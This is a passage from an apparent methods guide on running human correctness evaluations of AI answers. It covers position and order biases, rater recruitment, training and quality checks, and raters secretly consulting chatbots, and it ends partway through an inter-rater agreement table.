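A margin of error accounts for luck in the choice of questions, but not for habits that push many labels in the same direction. One such habit is position bias, where a rater favours an answer because of where it appears, such as on the left. The standard protocol guards against this by randomising the order of the answers, which takes so little effort that organisers don't need strong evidence of bias to justify it. They still need to know how large the bias might be, because random order protects the comparison between two systems but doesn't make the labels more accurate.

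### Experiments that tried both orders

Microsoft pays large numbers of people to judge results from its search engine, Bing. In *The Crowd is Made of People*, Thomas, Kazai and colleagues (2022) report two tests of whether people favour results shown on the left. In the first, 1,000 untrained people saw two pages of search results side by side and said which they preferred. The pages were identical except that one had a white background and the other had a neon green background that made the text hard to read. Of the 500 people who saw the green page on the left, 32% preferred it, compared with 21% of the 500 who saw it on the right.

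Most people preferred the white page in either position, so position did not outweigh an obvious difference in quality. But it did change the result by 11 percentage points. Assuming everyone picked one page or the other, the white page won 79% of the time on the left and 68% on the right, and the left-hand page won 55.5% of the time overall.

The second test used experienced judges and about 5,000 pairs of results pages. Judges saw each pair five times in each order, which produced more than 50,000 labels. Thomas and colleagues report that pages on the left gained about 2%. This is a relative gain, equivalent to a share of about 50.5% for the left and 49.5% for the right. Their chi-square statistic of 4.92 fits that split, whereas a 52% share for the left would have given about 80 with this many labels. The novices' figure on the same scale was 55.5%, so the experienced judges showed very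 little bias towards the left.

Thomas and colleagues attribute the smaller effect to the judges' experience. That is plausible, but the material also changed from one very odd pair of pages to thousands of ordinary ones, so comparing the two tests doesn't show how much experience helps.

A rule change on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, provided a much larger test. Users vote for the answers they find best. Until August 2009, answers with equal scores were listed oldest first, and after that they were listed in random order. Burghardt, Hogg and Lerman (2019), in *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems*, compared votes on pairs of tied answers from the network's main programming site, using about 200,000 votes from before the change and 2.8 million from after it. The older answer was up to 30% more likely to win a vote when it was always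 listed first than when the order was random. The advantage grew with the number of answers on the page. With 15 answers, the older one won about 45% of the votes when it was first and about 35% under random order, which implies about 25% when it was second.

Those figures are a poor guide to how raters check two answers, because a visitor facing 15 answers can vote without reading most of them, whereas a rater has to give a verdict on both. Burghardt and colleagues also ran a more comparable experiment, in which they asked workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), an online marketplace for small tasks, to choose the "most correct" answer to questions about English usage. The answers appeared one below another in random order. Workers favoured answers near the top when there were eight, but favoured the second when there were only two. The p-value for the two-answer result was below one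 in a million over 913 choices, which implies that the first answer won no more than about 42% of the time.

Burghardt and colleagues could not explain the preference for the second answer. When the page displayed invented popularity scores, with the higher score on top, the preference reversed and the first of two answers won 58% of the time. The direction of position bias can evidently change with the layout and the task, so organisers can't assume that the first answer has an advantage and subtract it.

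### Who chooses by position?

People who aren't paying attention may click the first option because it is easy. Gupta, Rigotti and Wilson (2021), in *The Experimenters' Dilemma*, measured this in simple economic games with three groups: students in a laboratory, MTurk workers, and people from Prolific, a site that recruits research participants. In two of the games, one option was better both for the player and for the two players together. In one of these, it paid the player $15 or $16, depending on what the other player did, while the alternative paid $10 or $11. Anyone who chose the lower amount had probably not understood the game or not looked. The researchers also varied which option came first.

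Gupta and colleagues estimated that 14% of the students, 19% of the Prolific participants and 60% of the MTurk workers chose without regard to the payoffs. Only the MTurk workers showed a bias towards the first option. The result for the students is weak, because only 24 of the 74 saw the options in reverse order, so the study could have missed a modest bias. The percentages don't apply to fact-checking, because the games gave people nothing to look up. But the pattern fits the Microsoft results, and position probably matters most to people who aren't engaged or can't tell the options apart, and so have little else to base a choice on.

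If so, position should affect correctness checks less than preference studies. A rater who has looked up the year the Eiffel Tower opened has no reason to prefer the left-hand answer. The risk is greatest when the rater couldn't find the fact or didn't try. None of these experiments tested this, since none asked people to judge separately whether each of two answers was factually correct.

### Figures that prove less than they seem to

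*Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith, 2026) reports that people preferred the second of two responses almost exactly half the time across 27,734 comparisons, but this figure can't show whether they had a position bias. Those people had voted earlier, for other projects, and the team randomly assigned the responses to first and second place afterwards. The share would have been close to 50% even if every voter had always clicked on the left. The language models that judged the same pairs did see the assigned order, and they chose the second response 52% to 61% of the time. The team also removed questions with an objectively correct answer, so even a 50% share that reflected the order voters saw would be weak evidence about how people check facts.

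Researchers can also see position bias where there may be none, for example when the correct answer always comes first. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gave people multiple-choice questions from several tests, including GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. On GPQA, the correct answer was always the first option, because the source file stored it there and the team's interface kept that order. People chose the first option 38.2% of the time on GPQA and 20.9% of the time on the other tests, and the team treated the difference as a possible sign of position bias. But the 38.2% is also the share of GPQA responses that were correct. It could reflect people knowing the answer, finding it online, clicking on the top option, or any mixture of these.

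Comparing GPQA with the other tests doesn't help to separate knowledge from position bias. Their questions had between two and 11 options, so the chance of randomly picking the first one varied, and the correct answer was not fixed in first place. Shuffling the GPQA options for each person would have separated the two, because people who knew the correct answer would have chosen it wherever it appeared, while those with a position bias would still have favoured the first option.

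Xu and colleagues also gave some people two answers suggested by a model. These people seemed to settle on the first and discount the second, even when the second was right. The team noticed this when reading through at most seven questions afterwards, so it is little more than a reason to run an experiment.

A third kind of figure comes from a study with the right design but too few labels. In *Asking for What Was Never Requested* (Levy, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026), two people judged which of two questions an AI agent should ask next. One rater chose the first question in 52.4% of the 63 pairs they decided, and the other did so in 50.0% of 68. Levy and colleagues conclude that neither rater "answered from position". The figures rule out a rater who always chose the first option, but the 95% intervals run from 40% to 64% and from 38% to 62%, so either rater could have favoured one position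 as strongly as Microsoft's novices did.

The table gives the number of labels needed for an 80% chance of detecting a lean towards one position at the usual 5% significance level. It counts only decisive labels, which favour one of the two answers.

| True share won by the left-hand answer | Decisive labels needed |
|---|---|
| 60% | About 190 |
| 55% | About 780 |
| 52% | About 4,900 |
| 50.5% | About 78,000 |

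In a correctness check where the systems differ on 26% of questions, as in the 200-question example, getting 4,900 decisive labels would require nearly 19,000 labelled pairs. Few evaluations are that large. An even split between left and right in a normal-sized study therefore shows only that the bias isn't very large, and the organisers still need to balance the order.

### The swap test

A more direct way to look for position bias is to show a rater the same two answers twice, in opposite orders. The choice followed the content if the rater picks the same answer both times, but not if the rater picks the same position.

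Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, ran this test on 75 MTurk workers, each of whom chose the better of two answers for 15 pairs in both orders. They report a bias of 0.20 for people, meaning that the same position won both times on 20% of pairs. They counted first and second place separately and reported the worse of the two. Random choices would score 0.24 or 0.25. It would be easy to conclude that people have less position bias than chance, but this measure doesn't work that way, as some invented raters show:

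| Rater | Same answer both times | First position both times | Second position both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always judges by content | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Always tosses a coin | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Judges 80% of pairs by content and picks the first position on the rest | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| Judges 20% of pairs by content and tosses a coin on the rest | 60% | 20% | 20% |

The last two raters would both score 0.20, although one is careful most of the time but has a strong position bias, while the other mostly guesses and has no bias. The two position columns distinguish them, because the gap between the columns measures bias and a high figure in both is a sign of guessing. A single figure of 0.20 therefore doesn't show whether people have position bias, or how much.

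For a correctness check, the swap test works best when applied to each answer separately. Suppose a rater accepts "1889" when it is on the left and rejects it when it is on the right. Position doesn't affect when the tower opened, so one of those verdicts is wrong, and another rater can check the evidence to find out which. Organisers can then count how many answers did better on each side. Careless raters will produce some of both, but only a position bias will make one count consistently larger.

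Raters who remember a pair tend to repeat their earlier verdict, which makes them look more consistent than they are. Putting many other items between the two showings reduces this problem. Showing each order to different people avoids it, as in Microsoft's test with the green page, but the organisers can measure the group's bias but can't tell which raters are responsible.

The test also doubles the rating work for each pair included. Adding new questions usually reduces uncertainty more than collecting more labels on old ones, so it makes sense to swap only a sample of pairs or to run the test in a pilot.

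### What random order does to the results

Suppose that careful raters would find system A correct on a share a of the questions and system B on a share b. The actual raters lean to the left, so that appearing there adds d to an answer's chance of being marked correct. If A is on the left for a share s of the questions, B is on the left for the other 1 − s, and the measured accuracies are

A: a + s × d

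B: b + (1 − s) × d

Subtracting one from the other gives a measured lead of

(a − b) + d × (2s − 1)

The last term is the error. In the example test, A's accuracy is 72% and B's is 64%. If d is 4 percentage points, the results depend on the arrangement as follows:

| Position of A's answers | A's measured accuracy | B's measured accuracy | A's measured lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always on the left | 76% | 64% | 12 points |
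| On the left for half the questions | 74% | 66% | 8 points |
| Always on the right | 72% | 68% | 4 points |

A fixed order can therefore raise the true lead of 8 points to 12 or cut it to 4, depending on which system the organisers put on the left. With random order, s averages one half, so the error averages zero, but any one test will usually have a small imbalance by chance. With 200 questions, A will be on the left for between 86 and 114 of them about 95% of the time. At either end of that range, the lead is off by about 0.6 points, which is small compared with a standard error of 3.6 points. With only 20 questions, A could easily be on the left for 14, which would shift the lead by 1.6 points.

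Counterbalancing removes even this imbalance by putting each system on the left equally often. The error is then zero if d is the same for every question. In practice d will vary, because position can't add much to an answer that every rater accepts anyway, so organisers should still assign the orders to questions at random. A program can do both by shuffling a list of 100 entries for "A on the left" and 100 for "B on the left", then assigning the entries to the questions. Alternating the sides would also give equal numbers, but a rater who noticed the pattern could follow one system through the whole test. If several people mark each question, each of them should get a separately shuffled list, or position will bias all the labels on a question towards the same system.

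### What it leaves uncorrected

The middle row of the table shows the correct lead, but both accuracies are 2 points too high because half of each system's answers had the left-hand advantage. In general, balancing the order leaves both accuracies inflated by about d/2. This matters to an organiser who wants to know whether a system is right often enough to use, but not to one who only wants to know which system is better.

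The labels can be used to estimate d. Under random order, left-hand and right-hand answers should be equally good on average, so any difference in how often raters accept them is a sign of bias. The calculation is the same as for A's lead over B, with "left" and "right" in place of the systems. If raters marked only the left-hand answer correct on 30 of 200 questions and only the right-hand one on 22, the estimate is 8/200, or 4 points. Its 95% interval runs from about −3 to 11, so one test of this size can detect only a large bias. Pooling several tests marked by the same raters gives a better estimate.

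Even a precise estimate of how much more often raters accept answers on the left wouldn't show how to correct the measured accuracies. Raters may accept too many answers on the left, or they may reject too many on the right, for example because they read that answer second and compare it with the first. Both habits produce the same gap, but the first makes measured accuracy too high and the second makes it too low. To find out which is happening, organisers can mix in answers whose correct verdicts they already know, put them on both sides, and see where raters make mistakes.

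Position bias can also shrink the measured lead of one system over another, even when the answers appear in random order. Suppose systems A and B have true accuracies a and b, but on a share p of the questions the rater doesn't read properly and marks the left-hand answer correct and the right-hand one incorrect. Each system is on the left for half of these questions on average, so the measured accuracies are (1 − p) × a + p/2 and (1 − p) × b + p/2, and A's lead is (1 − p) × (a − b). With p at 10%, A's accuracy falls from 72% to 69.8%, B's from 64% to 62.6%, and A's lead from 8 points to 7.2.

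Random order stops inattentive raters from favouring one system, but their judgements still add noise, because each one now favours a system at random. The share of questions on which the systems appear to differ rises from 26% to about 33%, and the standard error of A's lead rises from 3.6 to 4.1 points. In a typical test of 200 questions, A's lead would no longer be significant. Detecting it with 80% probability would take about 500 questions instead of 310.

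This kind of inattention also pulls every score towards 50%, so a weak system would look slightly better than it is and a strong one slightly worse. In the second example test, where the questions were much harder, A's accuracy would rise from 22% to 24.8%.

An experiment by Burghardt and colleagues gives some evidence that workers' choices, averaged over positions, partly reflect the answers themselves. Without popularity scores, they compared how often workers chose each of the two oldest answers to a question when the page showed only those two and when it showed eight. Position effects ran in opposite directions in the two layouts, but after averaging over positions, the results had a rank correlation of 0.58, where 1 would mean the same order. A correlation of that size still allows for considerable differences between the layouts.

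### The order of the buttons

The verdicts a rater chooses from are also listed in some order, and a rater in a hurry may click on whichever comes first. The MTurk workers in Gupta and colleagues' games did this when they had only two options. A list of four verdicts, plus "cannot tell" and "faulty question", gives an inattentive rater more options to skip.

Shuffling the answers only partly solves this problem. Suppose that raters click the first button without thinking for 5% of labels. If that button is "only A correct", those labels favour whichever system is in position A, and random order splits them evenly between the systems. But if it is "both correct", they count for both systems every time. In the example test, A's measured accuracy would then be 73.4%. With "neither correct" as the first button, it would be 68.4%, so the layout alone would change the result by 5 points. A's lead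 over B would be 7.6 points in both cases.

The obvious remedy is to vary the order of the buttons between raters. Each rater should keep the same order for every question, because people learn where a button is and would start to click the wrong one if it moved. Half of the raters can see "both correct" at the top and the other half at the bottom. If the two halves have marked similar questions and one accepts noticeably more answers, the order is probably affecting the results. Asking for a separate verdict on each answer shortens the list to "correct", "incorrect" and "cannot tell", so raters have fewer options to skip over, but the order should still vary between raters.

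### The order of the questions

Raters work through questions one after another, so an early verdict can influence later ones. One such effect is anchoring, in which a person's first judgement acts as a reference point for the next. Thomas and colleagues looked for it in more than 300,000 labels that almost 600 judges had given to web pages, on a five-step scale from "bad" to "perfect". They divided each judge's work into sessions, separated by breaks of more than an hour, and noted the first label in each. Later labels in a session tended to match the first, except when the first was the middling label "fair". When it was "bad", later labels were 9% more likely than usual to be "bad" and 14% less likely to be "perfect". When it was "perfect", later labels were 47% more likely than usual to be "perfect".

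Those percentages can't establish anchoring by themselves. A lenient judge tends to give high labels throughout a session, even if the first label doesn't influence the rest, and Thomas and colleagues found large differences in leniency between judges. They also found that the second label in a session was the most likely to match the first, the third was less likely, and the rate levelled off some time after the tenth. This decline is better evidence of anchoring, because leniency that stayed constant through a session would not cause it.

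Earlier studies that Thomas and colleagues cite found opposite order effects. In one, people who began with 20 high-quality documents gave lower labels to the documents that followed, as if their standards had risen. In another, people who saw a "perfect" document first were more likely to call the next one "perfect" too. Organisers therefore can't predict whether good early examples will raise or lower a rater's later labels.

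An answer's position should have little effect on how raters judge a plain fact. It affects borderline answers more, because raters may repeat their first decision. A rater who decides early on whether to accept "1960" for "July 4, 1960" may treat later bare years the same way. When both systems' answers appear together, this habit affects both systems, so it changes their accuracies more than the gap between them. It does more harm when raters mark all of one system's answers first, because the two systems then face different standards.

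Order can also affect scores by making a source familiar. Thomas and colleagues found that a website's score rose by about half a point out of 100 for each time the judge had seen the site before, so the fifth page from a site scored about 2 points higher than the first. A system whose answers raters have marked for months could have a similar advantage over a new one. Nobody has shown that this happens with factual verdicts, but organisers can guard against it by using new raters who have seen neither system.

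Giving each rater the questions in a different random order spreads these effects across the test, so that no question always comes first. Scores also rose as sessions went on, probably because of fatigue, and the random order stops this from always favouring the same questions. Starting every session with a few practice questions, whose labels don't count, can keep some of the anchoring out of the results. Ten would cover most of the period in which Thomas and colleagues saw it. The practice set should include correct, incorrect and borderline answers, and explain the right verdict after each one, so that the raters' first reference point is the written rule.

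## Who should the raters be?

Blinding and random order don't help a rater who can't find out whether an answer is right. Almost anyone can see that "Tulsa" means the same as "Tulsa, Oklahoma", but few people can tell whether an answer about drug interactions is safe, even with a search engine. Organisers therefore need to consider first what the raters have to verify, and then cost, speed and any stake the raters have in the result.

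| Raters | What they can verify | Cost and speed | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | Whether an answer matches a reference, and facts that a quick search settles | Cheap and fast | No stake in which system wins, but often a reason to hurry |
| Trained standing pool | The same, under longer and more detailed rules | Slow to set up, then fast | No stake in the result, but trained to judge as the organisers do |
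| Subject experts | Specialist claims, including mistakes in reference answers | Expensive and hard to recruit | Varies, since some have ties to the organisers or firm views on AI |
| The researchers | Whatever their own knowledge covers | No recruitment, but only practical for small samples | Weakest, because they may want one system to win |

Pramanik, Alabi and colleagues (2021), in *UNIQORN*, used crowd workers on a large scale to compare their question-answering system with ten others. A program accepted the answers that exactly matched a reference. For the rest, 91 MTurk workers marked 85,985 question-answer pairs. Each task contained 100 pairs covering about ten questions. The workers saw the reference answers and could search the web when unsure. The work cost about $8,000, or roughly nine cents a pair.

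The average task took 32 minutes, or 19 seconds per pair. That is long enough to match "St. Michael" with "Saint Michael", but not to research a fact. Each pair received one label, so the team could cover more questions for the same money but couldn't measure how often two workers would have disagreed.

DeepMind built a standing pool of raters to evaluate GopherCite, a system that supports each answer with a quotation. According to *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, the researchers first rated 20 pairs of answers themselves, then gave the same pairs to 100 people from a crowdsourcing platform. Only 24 agreed with the researchers often enough to join the pool. Three more rounds brought it to 113 people, who took part in repeated studies. Three of them rated each item. For some tests, the team used six new raters per item instead because it expected to discard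 some of their work.

GopherCite's raters used only what was on the screen to judge whether the quotation given with an answer was enough to convince them. They were checking whether the quotation supported the answer, which is easier to judge than whether the answer is true. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the system's answers often scored well for support but were rarely true.

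When the questions need specialist knowledge, organisers can recruit people who have it. For *Assessing Large Language Models on Climate Information*, Bulian, Schäfer and colleagues (2024) chose raters with a relevant education to judge answers to 300 questions about climate change. Candidates took a short tutorial and then an admission test, and three raters assessed each answer. Raters could briefly consult outside sources but were advised against extensive research, so their judgements depended partly on what they already knew.

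Experts have fewer answers to check if cheaper raters, such as crowd workers, mark every answer first and refer only those they disagree about or can't judge. The experts should also check a random sample of the remaining answers, because the cheaper raters may all accept the same plausible mistake.

Researchers who mark answers themselves know the rules best, but they also hope for a particular result, which could bias their marking. Kamalloo and colleagues reduced this risk by hiding which system had produced each answer. Blinding is harder when researchers have worked on one of the systems, because they may recognise its style. In that case, at least one rater from outside the team should mark the same answers.

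### Choosing and training raters

**Eligibility.** Crowdsourcing platforms let organisers filter people by country, language, education and approval rate, which is the share of their past work that other organisers approved. GopherCite's raters had to live in the UK, speak English as a first language and have at least an undergraduate degree. Such filters exclude people who would struggle with the language, but they don't show whether raters will read the answers. *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026), a study of opinions on Reddit, required MTurk workers to have an approval rate of at least 98% and 1,000 completed tasks, yet several of the most productive workers labelled posts without reading them. The study attributes this to organisers seldom rejecting bad work because they fear bad reviews from workers.

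A qualification test on sample items identifies people who can't do the task or don't understand the rules. It misses people who work carefully until they pass and then stop trying. Short tests are also unreliable. If a test has 20 items and a pass mark of 17, a rater with a long-run accuracy of 75% has about a 23% chance of passing, and a rater with a long-run accuracy of 90% has about a 13% chance of failing.

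**Training with feedback.** GopherCite's screening used four easy examples and showed raters the right verdict and the reason for it after each one. This feedback can correct misunderstandings, while a test alone only screens people out. About 85% of people got at least three right, as required. Easy examples show whether a rater has understood the instructions, but not how they will handle a borderline answer. Someone guessing between two options would get at least three of the four right 31% of the time, or 5% of the time with the four-way label.

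### Checking the work

**Check questions** are items with known verdicts, mixed in with the real ones to find raters who have stopped paying attention. They matter most when nearly all the answers are right. In *QAMPARI*, Amouyal, Wolfson and colleagues (2022) had 24 people check 30,259 proposed reference answers against Wikipedia pages, and 96.6% were valid. Someone who clicked "correct" every time would have agreed with careful raters on nearly every item. The team therefore inserted wrong answers in 10% of cases and rejected workers who missed them.

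Inserting wrong answers doesn't expose raters who reject too many answers, because a rater who rejects everything will catch every inserted one. To find such mistakes, Amouyal and colleagues checked all the "incorrect" verdicts themselves and 5% of the "correct" ones, about 2,500 answers in total. When raters compare two systems, the check questions should cover all four possible verdicts.

Check questions often fail to catch raters who make mistakes only on hard items, because an inserted error is usually easier to spot than a language model's plausible one. They also measure each rater only roughly. A rater who overlooks a quarter of wrong answers will usually miss between two and nine of 20 inserted errors, so a strict cutoff will remove some fairly good raters and keep some poor ones.

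A maximum time limit frees up tasks that raters have abandoned, but a limit that is too short discourages raters from looking things up. Pramanik and colleagues' limit of 120 minutes for a 32-minute task was therefore sensible. A minimum time helps identify raters who click through without reading, but not those who leave the page open while doing something else. It can also penalise raters who answer quickly because they already know the answer.

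**Pay.** The way organisers pay raters affects how much careless work they get. Payment per item rewards speed. Pramanik and colleagues paid $7 per task and aimed for $15 an hour, but at the average time the rate was about $13. Someone who clicked through a task in ten minutes would have earned $42 an hour. Hourly pay removes that incentive, but it rewards slow work and requires a reliable record of hours.

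Amouyal and colleagues paid their workers an average of $12.50 an hour. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) paid $12 an hour and raised the payment if the task took longer than estimated. Without such an adjustment, a rater who looks up every fact earns less per hour than one who guesses.

**Exclusion rules.** If organisers write down in advance when they will discard a rater's work, they can't later remove people for favouring a system the organisers didn't want to win. Disagreement with other raters is a weak reason to exclude someone. In the Brexit study, agreement in two batches rose from 0.746 and 0.710 to 0.866 and 0.908 after the team removed the workers it suspected and had others redo their items. Removing people for disagreeing is bound to raise agreement, so the increase doesn't prove that the labels became more accurate. The team had a better reason in this case, because it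 had inspected the work by hand.

Surveys face a similar problem with people who give false or careless answers. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, found that removing these respondents generally improves the data, but no single way of identifying them is reliable. That is a good reason to combine several of these measures.

### When the researchers are wrong

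Screening raters by their agreement with the researchers selects people who share the researchers' judgments, including the mistaken ones. Suppose the researchers are wrong on four items of the 20-item test, which has a pass mark of 17, because they relied on an outdated source. A rater who gets every item right agrees with them on only 16 and fails, while one who makes the same four mistakes scores 20. If the pool fills up with raters who share the researchers' mistakes, three of them will often give the same wrong verdict, and their agreement will look like a sign of quality.

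GopherCite's pass mark was also 85%, and it applied to which answer people preferred as well as to whether each was plausible and supported. Some of the 76 people who failed the first round may simply have had different tastes. An evaluation of correctness can avoid this problem by testing candidates only on factual verdicts and recording the evidence for each one. Someone outside the team should review the test before anyone takes it. Candidates should also be able to challenge a verdict, because if several good candidates fail the same item, the researchers' answer may be wrong.

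*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* used test questions on which earlier annotators had agreed strongly. This relies less on one researcher's opinion, but it favours easy questions and would keep any mistake that all the annotators shared. Amouyal and colleagues' method is safer because they inserted answers they already knew were wrong.

Organisers can also expect too much of raters. Thomas and colleagues point out that people who design a task know it too well to easily see what will confuse a newcomer.

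### Time of day, tiredness and task switching

Good raters also give different labels under different conditions. The Microsoft judges in Thomas and colleagues' study had read tens of pages of guidelines and passed a test. They were paid by the hour, and auditors regularly checked their work. Their scores for web pages still varied with the time of day. On a scale from 0 to 100, average scores ranged from 3.8 points below the overall mean late at night to 2.7 points above it during the day. This pattern remained after the team allowed for differences between judges, so it can't be explained by different people working at different hours.

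The day of the week mattered less, with a range of about 2 points, but the pattern varied by country. Judges in the United States gave higher scores at weekends, and judges in Spain gave very low scores on Mondays. In April 2021, one of Bing's daily measures fell by nearly 1.5 points almost overnight, though it normally varied by about 0.1. The measure returned to normal with new labels. The drop coincided with a major religious festival in the countries most affected, and the team suspects that some judges were tired or hungry, but can't prove this.

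These effects can be larger than the difference between two systems. Versions of a search engine usually differ by at most a few points, so a version scored at 4 a.m. could rank below an equally good one scored at noon. This can happen by accident if organisers have the old system scored before the new one.

Scores rose by about 1.1 points for each hour of a session, while each label took about 0.16 seconds less than the one before. Practice could explain the greater speed, but the scores also became more alike, so Thomas and colleagues think tired judges were checking less. In overnight sessions, scores fell as the session went on.

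The team also studied more than 300 million small tasks done by over 100,000 people, who worked on about two kinds of task a day on average. Accuracy on items with known labels was 0.3% lower for each additional kind of task, so the difference is small for most people. Switching may not be the cause, because people who are doing badly at one task may move to another.

The scores measured the quality of web pages, whereas the correctness of a date doesn't depend on when a rater checks it. Tiredness could still affect fact-checking, because a rater who stops looking things up will accept more mistakes that look plausible. As with anchoring, showing both systems' answers together largely protects the comparison between the systems, but not the accuracy measured for each one. Organisers can limit session length and repeat some items on another day to see whether the verdicts change.

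### Raters who ask a chatbot

A rater who is paid to check facts can paste the question and both answers into a chatbot and copy its verdict. The study would then no longer be a human check, and its organisers wouldn't know. The labels may become more accurate, since a current model can often answer questions that the rater can't. But if the chatbot is one of the systems being tested, or resembles one, it may accept the same mistakes it makes. If three raters consult the same chatbot, their judgments also aren't independent.

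The problem is worst when the human labels are used to test an automatic grader. If raters agree with the grader on 85% of answers when they judge for themselves, but copy 20% of their labels from the grader's model, measured agreement rises to 88%. Openly showing raters a model's suggestions also has this effect. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* reports an experiment in which 410 people labelled texts, some with a model's suggestions and some without. Those who saw the suggestions moved their labels towards them, and the model then scored better against those labels.

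How often raters secretly use AI is uncertain. The largest study, *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026), linked the ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users to 712,930 submissions they had made on Prolific. They had used ChatGPT for about 1% of the submissions, and 5% of the workers made 64% of the assisted ones. If everyone had submitted equally often, that 5% would have used ChatGPT for about 13% of their submissions and the other workers for about 0.4%. The researchers who commissioned the assisted work nearly always paid for it. The true rate may be higher, because the histories don't cover other chatbots, and people who share their histories may be unusually honest.

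The choice of platform can make a large difference to data quality. In mid-2025, Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran the same five-minute survey on Prolific and MTurk, admitting only people with approval rates above 98% on both. They flagged people who copied questions and pasted in text from elsewhere, or who admitted using AI. These were four of 50 people on Prolific and 41 of 49 on MTurk. Some of the 41 may have clicked at random when asked about AI, but that would also make their data unreliable. Recruitment companies vary too. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study for which Prolific provided the funding and the detector. The study flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but about 16% of 400 responses from a thirteenth.

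Most of this evidence comes from surveys and other general research tasks. Fact-checkers may be more tempted to use a chatbot, because they have to look things up anyway and it gives a verdict in seconds. Ordinary carelessness may still be the larger problem. Two researchers, Litman and Sulik, take that view in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, and Sulik blames boring surveys for some of the carelessness.

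### Why detection is difficult

Prolific has a check for AI use that looks for behaviour such as pasting text and switching browser tabs. Prolific's *Introducing authenticity checks* warns that it works only on free-text questions and unfairly flags people whose task requires outside sources. It is therefore no use when raters judge correctness by searching the web and clicking on a verdict. About half of the AI-assisted submissions in the ChatGPT study involved restricted response types, which this check doesn't cover. Prolific also offers a check that works on every type of question, but it is meant to detect automated agents, not people who ask a chatbot and then click on a verdict themselves.

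Even for free text, a flag is weaker evidence of AI use than it seems. Prolific's *Authenticity checks* reports that 98.7% of flags were right in testing, and that the check flagged 0.6% of honest responses. If only 10 of 1,000 responses involve AI, a check that finds all ten will also flag about six honest ones, so about 63% of its flags will be right. Organisers should look for other evidence before they refuse to pay someone.

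The usual alternatives have weaknesses as well:

- **Attention checks:** chatbots can answer them easily.
- **Asking people:** all 150 of Xu and Malkin's Prolific participants denied using AI, including those whose copying and pasting suggested otherwise.
- **Looking for unusual speed:** the people they flagged took longer than the others, with a median of about ten minutes against six, though the difference was not statistically significant.
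- **Blocking copy and paste:** on MTurk this seemed to reduce AI use, but 29% of participants then gave poor answers, such as "yes" to an open question.

Many researchers still rely on speed to detect AI use. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had collected written responses from crowd workers. Of these, 44 had noticed AI use, and 28 of the 44 named unusually fast work as a sign of it. Fast work is a good reason to suspect carelessness, but a worker who takes longer may still be using a chatbot.

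Comparing raters' multiple-choice labels with a model's is more promising. In *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) measure how much workers agree with each other beyond what the model's labels would explain. If two raters both reject an answer that the model accepts, they probably learned something that the model didn't tell them. Organisers can apply the same idea by including check questions that popular chatbots get wrong but raters can answer with a careful search. They must replace these questions often, because new models will get them right.

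The instructions should specify whether raters may use AI, and whether that includes the AI-written summaries that search engines now display. Xu and Malkin asked 50 Prolific participants to avoid AI, and none showed signs of using it. Of another 50 who weren't asked, four did. That difference is too small to show that asking works, but asking is easy. Raters can also give the web page and the sentence they based each verdict on. A chatbot can supply those too, but someone can check whether the page supports the verdict.

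### What to report about the raters

Readers can't judge the labels without knowing who produced them and how. A study should report:

- how many raters took part, how many answers each one marked, and how many people marked each answer
- where the organisers found them, what qualifications they had, and any ties to the organisers or the systems
- what they could see and consult, including search engines and AI tools
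- the training and the qualification test, who decided the right verdicts, and how many candidates passed
- the pay, and what it came to per hour at the median time
- the dates of the marking, and whether raters marked all the systems over the same period
- the rules for discarding work, how much the organisers discarded, and the result with that work included
- any suspected AI use and what the organisers did about it
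- how often raters accepted wrong check answers and rejected right ones

In Velutharambath and colleagues' survey, six of the 44 researchers who had suspected AI use in responses said that they kept those responses in their data without treating them differently.

Readers can use the raters' error rates on check questions to correct the results. In the 200-question example, raters put system A's accuracy at 72% and B's at 64%. If the raters accept 10% of wrong check answers and reject 4% of right ones, a system with true accuracy a has a measured accuracy of 0.96a + 0.10(1 − a). Solving for a gives about 72% for A and 63% for B, so A's lead grows from 8 points to about 9. The correction is valid only if the check answers are as hard to judge as the real ones.

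## How far do raters agree, and how much does it matter?

Organisers use check questions to compare raters with known verdicts, but the real answers have no known verdict, so organisers compare the raters with each other. The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items to which two raters give the same label. It can look high just because most items deserve the same label. Two raters who each accepted 90% of answers at random, without reading them, would agree on about 82%.

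Kappa corrects for this. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures, gives the formula that the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two raters would agree if each assigned labels at random but used each label as often as they actually did. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means less than chance.

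### Kappa in a blinded test

*Can We Trust the Judges?* (Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues, 2026) includes a full table of two evaluators' labels. The team built a program that adds factual errors to a correct answer in steps, from a single wrong date to an answer with few true details left. To test it, they had a human expert do the same task. The evaluators saw the program's version and the expert's side by side, without knowing which was which. For each pair, they chose the version that better fitted the intended level of error, or accepted or rejected both.

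The options have the same form as the four-way label, but these are not correctness judgements, because most of the answers were deliberately wrong. The table covers the 80 pairs that were meant to contain errors, with one evaluator's choices in the rows and the other's in the columns.

| | Program better | Both good | Both bad | Expert better | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Program better** | 6 | 14 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
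| **Both good** | 7 | 32 | 0 | 5 | 44 |
| **Both bad** | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| **Expert better** | 2 | 8 | 0 | 3 | 13 |
| **Total** | 15 | 56 | 0 | 9 | 80 |

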